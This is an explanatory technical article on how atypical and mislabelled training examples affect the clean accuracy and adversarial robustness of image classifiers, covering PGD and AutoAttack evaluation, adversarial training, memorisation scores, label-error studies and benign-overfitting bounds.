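# Effects of atypical and mislabelled training examples on clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

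## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from a training set of pictures that people have already labelled, and nearly every training set contains some odd ones. CIFAR-100, a research dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes, includes a picture labelled "plate" that looks very much like an apple. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) use it in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* to show how one example can affect two classes. A classifier that fits this picture, and then gives the label "plate" to other pictures with similar features, will confuse apples with plates. But a classifier that doesn't fit it may mislabel any equally unusual plates in the test set. Whether fitting the picture does more good than harm depends partly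 on whether the classifier must handle only ordinary pictures or also pictures that someone has tampered with.

### Four kinds of training example

A typical example is one whose label a model can predict from the rest of its class, such as a red apple in a class full of red apples. An atypical example is correctly labelled but looks unlike most of its class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. Researchers distinguish typical from atypical examples with a memorisation score, which compares how often models label an example correctly with and without it in the training set. A mislabelled example has the wrong label, usually by mistake, such as an apple labelled "plate". A poisoned example comes from an attacker who alters the training data to damage the resulting model, for instance by changing the labels on a batch of apples to "plate".

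Training adjusts a model using only the pixels and the recorded label. The odd plate, the misfiled apple and the sabotaged apple are all apple-like pictures labelled "plate", so they can push a model in much the same direction. The remedies differ, though, because the misfiled apple's label can be corrected, while the odd plate's label is already right.

The field's terms blur these distinctions. Xu and colleagues call atypical examples "poisoning" if they resemble another class and lower accuracy on typical examples. Nobody planted these examples, so "harmful atypical examples" is a safer name. Many other papers sort examples by difficulty. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes hard examples as unrepresentative outliers of a class or data with corrupted labels. A finding about hard examples may therefore be about unusual pictures,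 wrong labels, or an unknown mixture of the two.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the worst small change they can find to each picture. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the maximum size of that change, measured in a stated norm (a rule for expressing the size of a change to many numbers as a single number).

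Four datasets supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, in colour pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high.
- CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, with a tenth as many training pictures per class.
- Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of the much larger ImageNet collection, with 200 classes.

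The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest effect on any single value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and each runs from 0 to 255. The attacker can therefore raise or lower every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. To a person the picture usually looks the same. The main alternative, the $\ell_2$ norm, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, typically to about 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

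Adversarial risk expresses the same idea as a probability. For a classifier $f$ and a random picture $x$ with correct label $y$, it is

$$\Pr\big[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

Adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker may choose to change nothing. Robust accuracy against a perfect attacker would estimate one minus the adversarial risk. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that robust accuracy measured with real attacks is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed where the known ones failed.

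Clean and robust accuracy can be very far apart. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, a standard network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

### How an attack finds the worst change

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based both their tests and their defence on it. PGD needs access to the network's internals and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The attack runs as follows.

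1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Push any value that has left the budget, or the valid range of brightness, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
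5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x^t$ for the picture after $t$ steps,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of two levels each, within a budget of eight levels. Seven such steps could carry a value 14 levels, so the projection does real work.

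Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. A single CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with this method labelled 56.1% of test pictures correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust although a small harmful change exists, a problem known as gradient masking.

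AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

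Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, while a released model from Mądry's group fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, now uses AutoAttack as its standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Much of the research on atypical examples still reports PGD figures, which are reasonably good for comparing two networks trained in nearly the same way but less reliable for measuring how robust either one is.

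### Training against the attack

Standard training chooses parameters that make the loss small on the unaltered training pictures. Adversarial training, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, still call the most widely used defence, makes the loss small on attacked versions of them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

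The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for one picture $x$ with label $y$, the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the data, in practice over the training set. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters $\theta$ for which even the worst-case loss is low. For each batch of pictures, PGD produces attacked versions and the trainer updates the network on those as if they were ordinary data. The next time the same pictures come up, PGD attacks them afresh. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attacked pictures as ordinary data when the functions are smooth and the maxima are exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

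The label $y$ stays fixed throughout, which matters for atypical examples. Standard training trains the model to predict "plate" only for the apple-like picture itself, while adversarial training does so for every picture within the budget around it. If the recorded label is wrong, adversarial training trains the model to predict the wrong answer across that whole neighbourhood.

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but lowers their clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Network size also mattered. When they trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label.

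*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that makes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy explicit. The paper splits robust error exactly into ordinary error and "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an attacker can change to a different answer within the perturbation budget. The two can conflict, as in a toy example where the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can defeat it everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same answer has lower robust error, because it is wrong only half the time, with or without an attacker.

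TRADES gives each part its own term:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked pictures, with weight $1/\lambda$. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. The recorded label appears only in the first term, so a wrong label enters the loss only through the clean picture. Once the network has fitted that label, however, the second term trains it to make the same prediction on nearby pictures.

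PGD can overestimate the robust accuracy of TRADES models. AutoAttack lowered the main published CIFAR-10 result from 56.43% to 53.08%, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later examined the same problem.

Robust accuracy has risen since, but it remains well below clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at a budget of 8/255. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the averages are 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. On CIFAR-100, the average robust accuracy is 32.12%. The leading models are very large networks. ResNet18, a small network common in research on training examples, reaches about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). It is unclear how far findings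 from networks of that size carry over to the best models.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, practitioners commonly train for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to hold steady or improve even after the network fits every training label. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust test accuracy can instead fall late in training, an effect called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

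The table restates some of their results as accuracies. "Best" is the point in training when robust test accuracy was highest. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
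| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so clean accuracy alone would not have shown the damage. On ImageNet, both fell, but this result is noisier and comes from further training an already trained model.

Stopping training early recovers most of the lost robust accuracy. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, Rice and colleagues came within 0.2 percentage points of the best robust accuracy that a small CIFAR-10 network reached at any point in training. Used alone, penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding images labelled by another classifier helped, but only in combination with early stopping.

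The finding also changed how earlier methods compare. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, had a robust error of 42.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES under the same attack. TRADES also overfits, and its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when training ran to the end. Croce and Hein later tested released models from both groups with AutoAttack and found almost equal robust accuracy, 53.42% for early-stopped PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES. A difference of a few points in robust accuracy may therefore reflect when training stopped rather than the method used, which is a reason to check whether experiments that remove or relabel training examples report figures from the best checkpoint or the last.

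Researchers still disagree about why robust overfitting happens. One suspected cause is the atypical and mislabelled examples that a network fits late in training. Testing this requires a way to identify those examples.

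## How atypical examples are identified and why fitting them raises clean accuracy

To find a picture's memorisation score, researchers train many networks with it and many without it. If 19 of 20 networks trained with the picture get it right, but only 4 of 20 trained without it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Networks learn little about this picture from the others, so those that get it right have mostly memorised its label. For a typical picture, the counts might be 20 of 20 and 19 of 20, which gives a score of 0.05.

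### The memorisation score and influence

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the score its formal definition. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$, and the example $i$ with picture $x_i$ and recorded label $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h \leftarrow A(S)$ means that $A$ produces the network $h$ from $S$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the network's starting parameters. A score near zero usually means that networks get the picture right whether or not they were trained on it. It can also mean that they get it wrong in both cases, but this is rare in standard training because networks fit nearly every label.

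Influence applies the same comparison to a test picture. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$, with picture $x'_j$ and label $y'_j$, as

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

The memorisation score is therefore an example's influence on itself.

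Removing examples one at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. Each CIFAR-100 picture was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so the same 4,000 networks give a score for every picture. They estimated how much a picture was memorised by comparing the accuracy on that picture of networks trained with it and networks trained without it, and estimated its influence on a test picture by comparing the same two groups' accuracy on the test picture. Their error bound implies a typical error below 0.04 for a CIFAR-100 score.

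They also tried training one full network and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 CIFAR-100 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. Most memorisation seems to happen in the earlier layers, so retraining only the last layer can't replace the full method.

The score can miss memorised examples because, as *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, it measures whether a network can work out a label from the rest of the training set. If two nearly identical pictures both differ from everything else in their class, a network trained without one can still learn its label from the other, so both get low scores even if a network trained on both has memorised them. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, so some pictures scored as typical are probably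 unusual ones with a near-duplicate in the training set.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Classical theory treats fitting odd examples as overfitting. It recommends limiting a model's complexity so that the model learns general patterns and ignores outliers. Networks that fit everything nevertheless get the best test results on many benchmarks, and Feldman offered an explanation:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long-tailed" means.
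2. A learner often can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one member.
3. In a training set of $n$ pictures, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Feldman calls these lone examples singletons.
4. If a singleton's subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all pictures, fitting it should improve accuracy on about one test picture in $n$. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, fitting the singleton gains almost nothing.
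5. A single picture doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is. A learner that wants the useful singletons must therefore fit the useless ones too.

Feldman then put a price on refusing to fit them. When all labels are correct,

$$\mathrm{error}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}],$$

where opt is the lowest expected test error that any algorithm could reach, and

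$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ examples is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has supplied exactly one training example. It is also the share of test pictures the learner risks misclassifying if it gets that example wrong.

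Feldman considered $n$ = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the $k$-th most common having frequency proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and leaving one unfitted lowers accuracy by about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons is wrong nine times in ten. Its extra error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

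The result depends on many subpopulations having frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman shows that if every subpopulation were either common or extremely rare, not fitting the singletons would barely reduce accuracy. For images, the argument also depends on what Feldman calls coupling, which means that a network's prediction on one image carries over to others in the same subpopulation. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers and argues that it is likely for deep networks.

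The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a singleton's recorded label is still more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to fit it, although the expected gain shrinks as the label becomes less certain. A learner does not need to fit an ordinary apple labelled "plate", because it can infer the correct label from the many other apples in the training set, and fitting the wrong label can be harmful. Feldman's theory concerns only clean accuracy and includes no attacker.

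### How much accuracy atypical examples contribute

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing examples with high memorisation scores and retraining. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The high-score examples therefore helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though they included mislabelled pictures and useless outliers. But the loss was small for almost a third of the dataset, so most of these examples must each contribute very little.

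CIFAR-100 has an even larger share of high scores. Xu and colleagues count an example as atypical if it scores above 0.15 and as typical if it scores below 0.02. About 40% of the training set scores above 0.15. Feldman and Zhang use 0.25 as their threshold for significant memorisation, and 36% of the training set exceeds it. The scores have no natural cutoff, so the number of atypical examples in a study depends partly on the threshold.

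Feldman's theory also predicts that individual memorised examples help a model classify specific test pictures. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test pictures in those pairs | Test pictures that depend on only one training example |
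|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, which make up at most about 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 linked test pictures it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is much stronger evidence than the ImageNet removal, because the theory predicted that the loss would be concentrated on the linked pictures.

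Some of the benefit comes from overlap between the training and test sets. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100. Memorising such a training image improves test accuracy because the test set contains nearly the same image, which would seldom happen in real use. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

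*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks rather than image classification. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features. Feldman and Zhang used standard training. When Xu and colleagues used adversarial training, they found that fitting atypical examples hardly improves robust accuracy on similar test images.

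### Cheaper measures of difficulty

Few research groups can train thousands of networks for every dataset, so many studies of atypical examples use other measures.

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the consistency score, the measure most closely related to the memorisation score. A picture's consistency score is the average accuracy on that picture of networks trained without it, over training sets ranging from 10% to 90% of the data. A low score means that networks usually fail to predict the picture's recorded label, even when they train on a lot of other data. At any one training-set size, this held-out accuracy corresponds to the second term in the memorisation formula. Because standard networks fit almost every example they train on, the first term is close to one, and the memorisation score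 is roughly one minus the held-out accuracy.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measure how wrong networks are about a training example early in training. Their EL2N score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - y\|_2,$$

where $p(x)$ lists the network's probability for each class and $y$ has a one for the recorded label and zeros elsewhere. The score is zero for a confident correct answer and about 1.41 for complete confidence in some other class. Paul and colleagues averaged it over ten networks after 10 or 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the lowest scorers were plain, standard views of each class, while the highest were blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds.

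Cumulative training error, which Lee and colleagues use, counts how often a network misclassifies an example during training, and so reflects how quickly the network learns it. Similar pictures push the parameters in the same direction, so the network learns them early, but it has to learn an isolated picture more or less from that picture alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between this measure, which takes only one training run, and the consistency score.

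In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) propose a newer measure, "escape noise", which also needs only one network. It is the amount of random noise that must be added to a trained network's hidden layers before the network gives its original answer no more than half the time. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, pictures with high memorisation scores and low consistency scores tended to have low escape noise, so the network's answers on them were easily changed by noise.

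| Measure | What it captures | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation score | How much fitting the label depends on the example itself | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Consistency score | How well other data predict the recorded label | 2,000 for each training-set size |
| EL2N | Size of the error early in training | 10, partly trained |
| Cumulative training error | How long the network takes to learn the label | 1 |
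| Escape noise | How easily internal noise changes the answer | 1 |

These measures may not be interchangeable. Paul and colleagues compared EL2N with memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang had supplied for 1,015 CIFAR-100 examples, and found no correlation. This is surprising, since both scores should be high for atypical images, but the choice of examples may explain it. Feldman and Zhang also found exactly 1,015 high-influence pairs on CIFAR-100, and every training example in those pairs has a memorisation score of at least 0.25. If the supplied scores were for those examples, Paul and colleagues were comparing atypical images only with one another, and could easily have missed a correlation that exists across the whole dataset.

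### Telling rare examples from wrong labels

All the measures in the table except escape noise compare the recorded label with a network's predictions, and escape noise tends to correlate with the others. Networks trained without the apple-like plate or the apple mislabelled "plate" call both pictures apples, and networks trained on them eventually call both plates. Both pictures therefore get a high memorisation score, a low consistency score, a high EL2N score and a large cumulative error. The training set may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases, and the plate is useful only because similar plates exist elsewhere.

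Influence can reveal this usefulness if the test set contains a similar plate. But a low influence doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because a correctly labelled picture may have no counterpart in the test set. *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorisation research, notes that networks are likely to memorise all the examples in the tail, but only some of these have much effect on any test example. Li and colleagues complain that much of the research treats atypical and noisy examples as one group, so methods for suppressing noise also discard valid rare examples.

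In practice, mislabelled examples can often be separated from atypical ones because many wrong labels belong to ordinary pictures. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of CIFAR-10 and ranked the training examples by how quickly they were learned. More than 95% of the slowest quarter had random labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, mislabelled pictures generally had the lowest consistency scores, and rare but correctly labelled pictures scored just above them.

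Recent detection methods follow a network's predictions throughout training. One simple signal is entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that entropy falls steadily for most correctly labelled pictures and stays high for mislabelled ones, but does not reliably separate mislabelled pictures from hard, correctly labelled ones. The paper also tracks whether the network's prediction matches the recorded label. The two usually match throughout training for easy pictures, match some of the time for hard, correctly labelled pictures, and mostly do not match for mislabelled ones. A network's confidence rises slowly on hard, correctly labelled pictures, and a simple cut-off on the loss would discard them. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also aims to keep these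 pictures.

*LiLAW* (2025) compares several detectors on CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomly corrupted. The results below give the probability that a detector ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspect than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | After 3 passes through the data | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| EL2N | 0.918 | 0.757 |
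| Forgetting events | 0.500 | 0.578 |

Area under the margin is the gap between the network's output for the recorded label and its highest output for any other class, averaged over training. Forgetting events count how often a network gets an example right and later gets it wrong. These counts are not very informative early in training because a network can't forget a label it hasn't learned. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports that they also don't distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones, and names area under the margin as one method that does.

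Mislabelled pictures are easier to tell from atypical ones when labels are corrupted at random than when the errors are real, because most randomly corrupted pictures are ordinary members of their true class. Feldman argues that the wrong labels in most benchmarks belong mainly to relatively atypical pictures. If a correctly labelled picture looks like another class, the model's predictions will persistently disagree with its label, just as they do for a mislabelled picture, so someone has to look at the picture to tell whether the label is wrong.

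### Label errors in standard benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people look at thousands of pictures to check their labels. Software first flagged pictures for which a network that had not trained on them gave the recorded label a low probability compared with some other class. Five paid workers then examined each flagged picture, and Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

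| Test set | Pictures | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The average label error rate across ten image, text and audio datasets was 3.3%, and QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, had the highest rate at about 10%. These rates are lower bounds, because the workers checked only the examples that the software flagged. The rates also include unclear cases. Most workers agreed on the software's suggested replacement for 318 of the 585 CIFAR-100 errors. For most of the rest, no answer had a majority.

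On CIFAR-100, the workers upheld the original label for 1,650 of the 2,235 flagged pictures, or 74%. On CIFAR-10 they upheld 80%. Deleting every flagged picture would therefore have removed far more correct examples than wrong ones. One of the wrongly flagged pictures was an unusual view of an aeroplane from inside its cockpit. The contrast with the 95% success rate on random labels is partly due to real errors being much rarer, and the two tests used different methods. Still, it shows that a result on artificial noise guarantees little about a real dataset.

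The CIFAR-100 figure also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' description of the dataset as having no or very few wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues checked only the test set. If the training set has the same error rate, and if every wrong label in it has a memorisation score above 0.15, then roughly one in seven of the examples that Xu and colleagues call atypical is mislabelled. Wrong labels alone therefore can't explain the large number of high scores, but studies that select CIFAR-100 examples by score probably include both mislabelled and correctly labelled examples.

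Label errors in the test set can also make memorisation look more useful than it is. Northcutt and colleagues compared networks on test images whose labels human reviewers had corrected. They found that larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Some of the clean accuracy a network gains by fitting unusual training labels may therefore come from repeating the labellers' mistakes.

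## Why fitting mislabelled examples makes a classifier vulnerable

Suppose one apple picture among thousands in a training set is labelled "plate". A classifier that fits every training label classifies that picture as a plate. An attacker can then take any correctly classified apple picture that differs from the mislabelled one by no more than the perturbation budget, and cause a misclassification by changing it into the mislabelled picture.

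Clean accuracy may not reflect this vulnerability. In the extreme case, the classifier is wrong on only one exact picture, which a test set will almost never contain. How much accuracy falls under attack depends on how many inputs lie near a mislabelled example and how far the error extends around it.

### Benign overfitting

A model interpolates when it fits every training label, right or wrong. Many interpolating models predict new inputs almost as well as any model could, even when trained on noisy labels, and researchers call this benign overfitting. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that it happens for a standard type of linear classifier under much wider conditions than earlier work had covered. The proof mainly requires many more features than training examples, so that the examples point in nearly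 perpendicular directions. The result covers only clean error.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, connected benign overfitting to adversarial attacks. One of their classifiers takes a weighted vote among the training examples nearest to an input, and an example's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. The wrong label therefore wins the vote at a mislabelled example, but correctly labelled neighbours outvote it a short distance away.

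Each wrong label therefore sits in a small region of wrong predictions. As the training set grows, these regions become more numerous but shrink so fast that their total probability falls to zero, and the classifier's clean error approaches the best possible. Belkin and colleagues proved that if every input has some chance of being mislabelled, then for any distance, however small, a large enough training set almost certainly leaves every input within that distance of an error. This fits the familiar observation that neural networks handle random changes to a picture well but fail when an attacker searches for a harmful one. The theorem doesn't specify how large the training set has to be.

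### A bound with numbers in it

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave a number. They assumed that much of the data falls into $k$ balls of radius $\rho$, with these properties:

- Together the balls contain at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs.
- Each ball contains at least a share $c_2/k$.
- All inputs in any one ball belong to the same class.

Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

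$$m \;\ge\; \frac{k}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2\rho$. The budget is twice the radius because two points in the same ball can be that far apart.

Take 100 separate balls that each contain 0.9% of the data, so that $c_1 = c_2 = 0.9$. With 1% label noise and 95% confidence, the bound is 100/(0.01 × 0.9) × ln(2,000), or about 84,500 examples. The proof is short enough to follow with these numbers:

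1. A random training example lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability 0.009 × 0.01, or 0.00009.
2. The chance that none of 84,500 examples does so is about 0.0005.
3. With 100 balls, the chance that any ball escapes is at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%.
4. Otherwise every ball contains a mislabelled example that the classifier has fitted, and an attacker can move any input in the ball onto it.

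Adversarial risk is then at least 0.9, although only one label in a hundred is wrong. The clean error can still be zero, because the theorem also covers a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points. The risk builds up gradually before the training set reaches 84,500 examples. With 10,000 examples, about 59% of the balls would already contain a mislabelled one, so the expected adversarial risk would be at least 0.53.

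Real pictures fit the assumptions poorly. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, two pictures in the same ball could differ by at most eight levels in any pixel value, so they would be near-duplicates. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, also doubted that each ball would contain only one class. They found that CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are not much farther apart than pictures from the same class.

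### Wrong labels in MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues also tested the effect on neural networks, starting with an artificial problem called toy-MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by copying one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 and adding random noise to the pixels. They then flipped a chosen fraction of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They attacked the network using PGD with 400 steps and a perturbation budget of 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

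When pixel noise was low, all the copies of a digit looked almost the same, and the network couldn't fit the wrong labels. Its training error stayed high, while its test error and adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network could tell individual copies apart and fitted every label. Test error then rose with the share of wrong labels, and adversarial error rose faster. At the highest pixel noise, with a variance of 1, adversarial error rose sharply over a range of shares of wrong labels in which test error stayed close to zero.

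This comparison is good evidence that fitting wrong labels reduces robustness, because the low-noise networks also trained on wrong labels but didn't fit them and remained robust. However, the pixel noise also changed between the conditions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

Sanyal and colleagues then projected the network's activations just before its last layer onto two dimensions to see where the successful attacks ended up. Most of the attacked 0s that the network now classified as 1s lay close to 0s mislabelled "1" in the training set, and the same held with the digits reversed. The basic argument predicts this, but the pictures are close in the network's internal representation, not in their pixels. With a pixel-noise variance of 1, any two training pictures differ by far more than 64/255 at some pixel, so the attacker couldn't have turned one into the other. The error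 must therefore have spread well beyond the mislabelled pictures.

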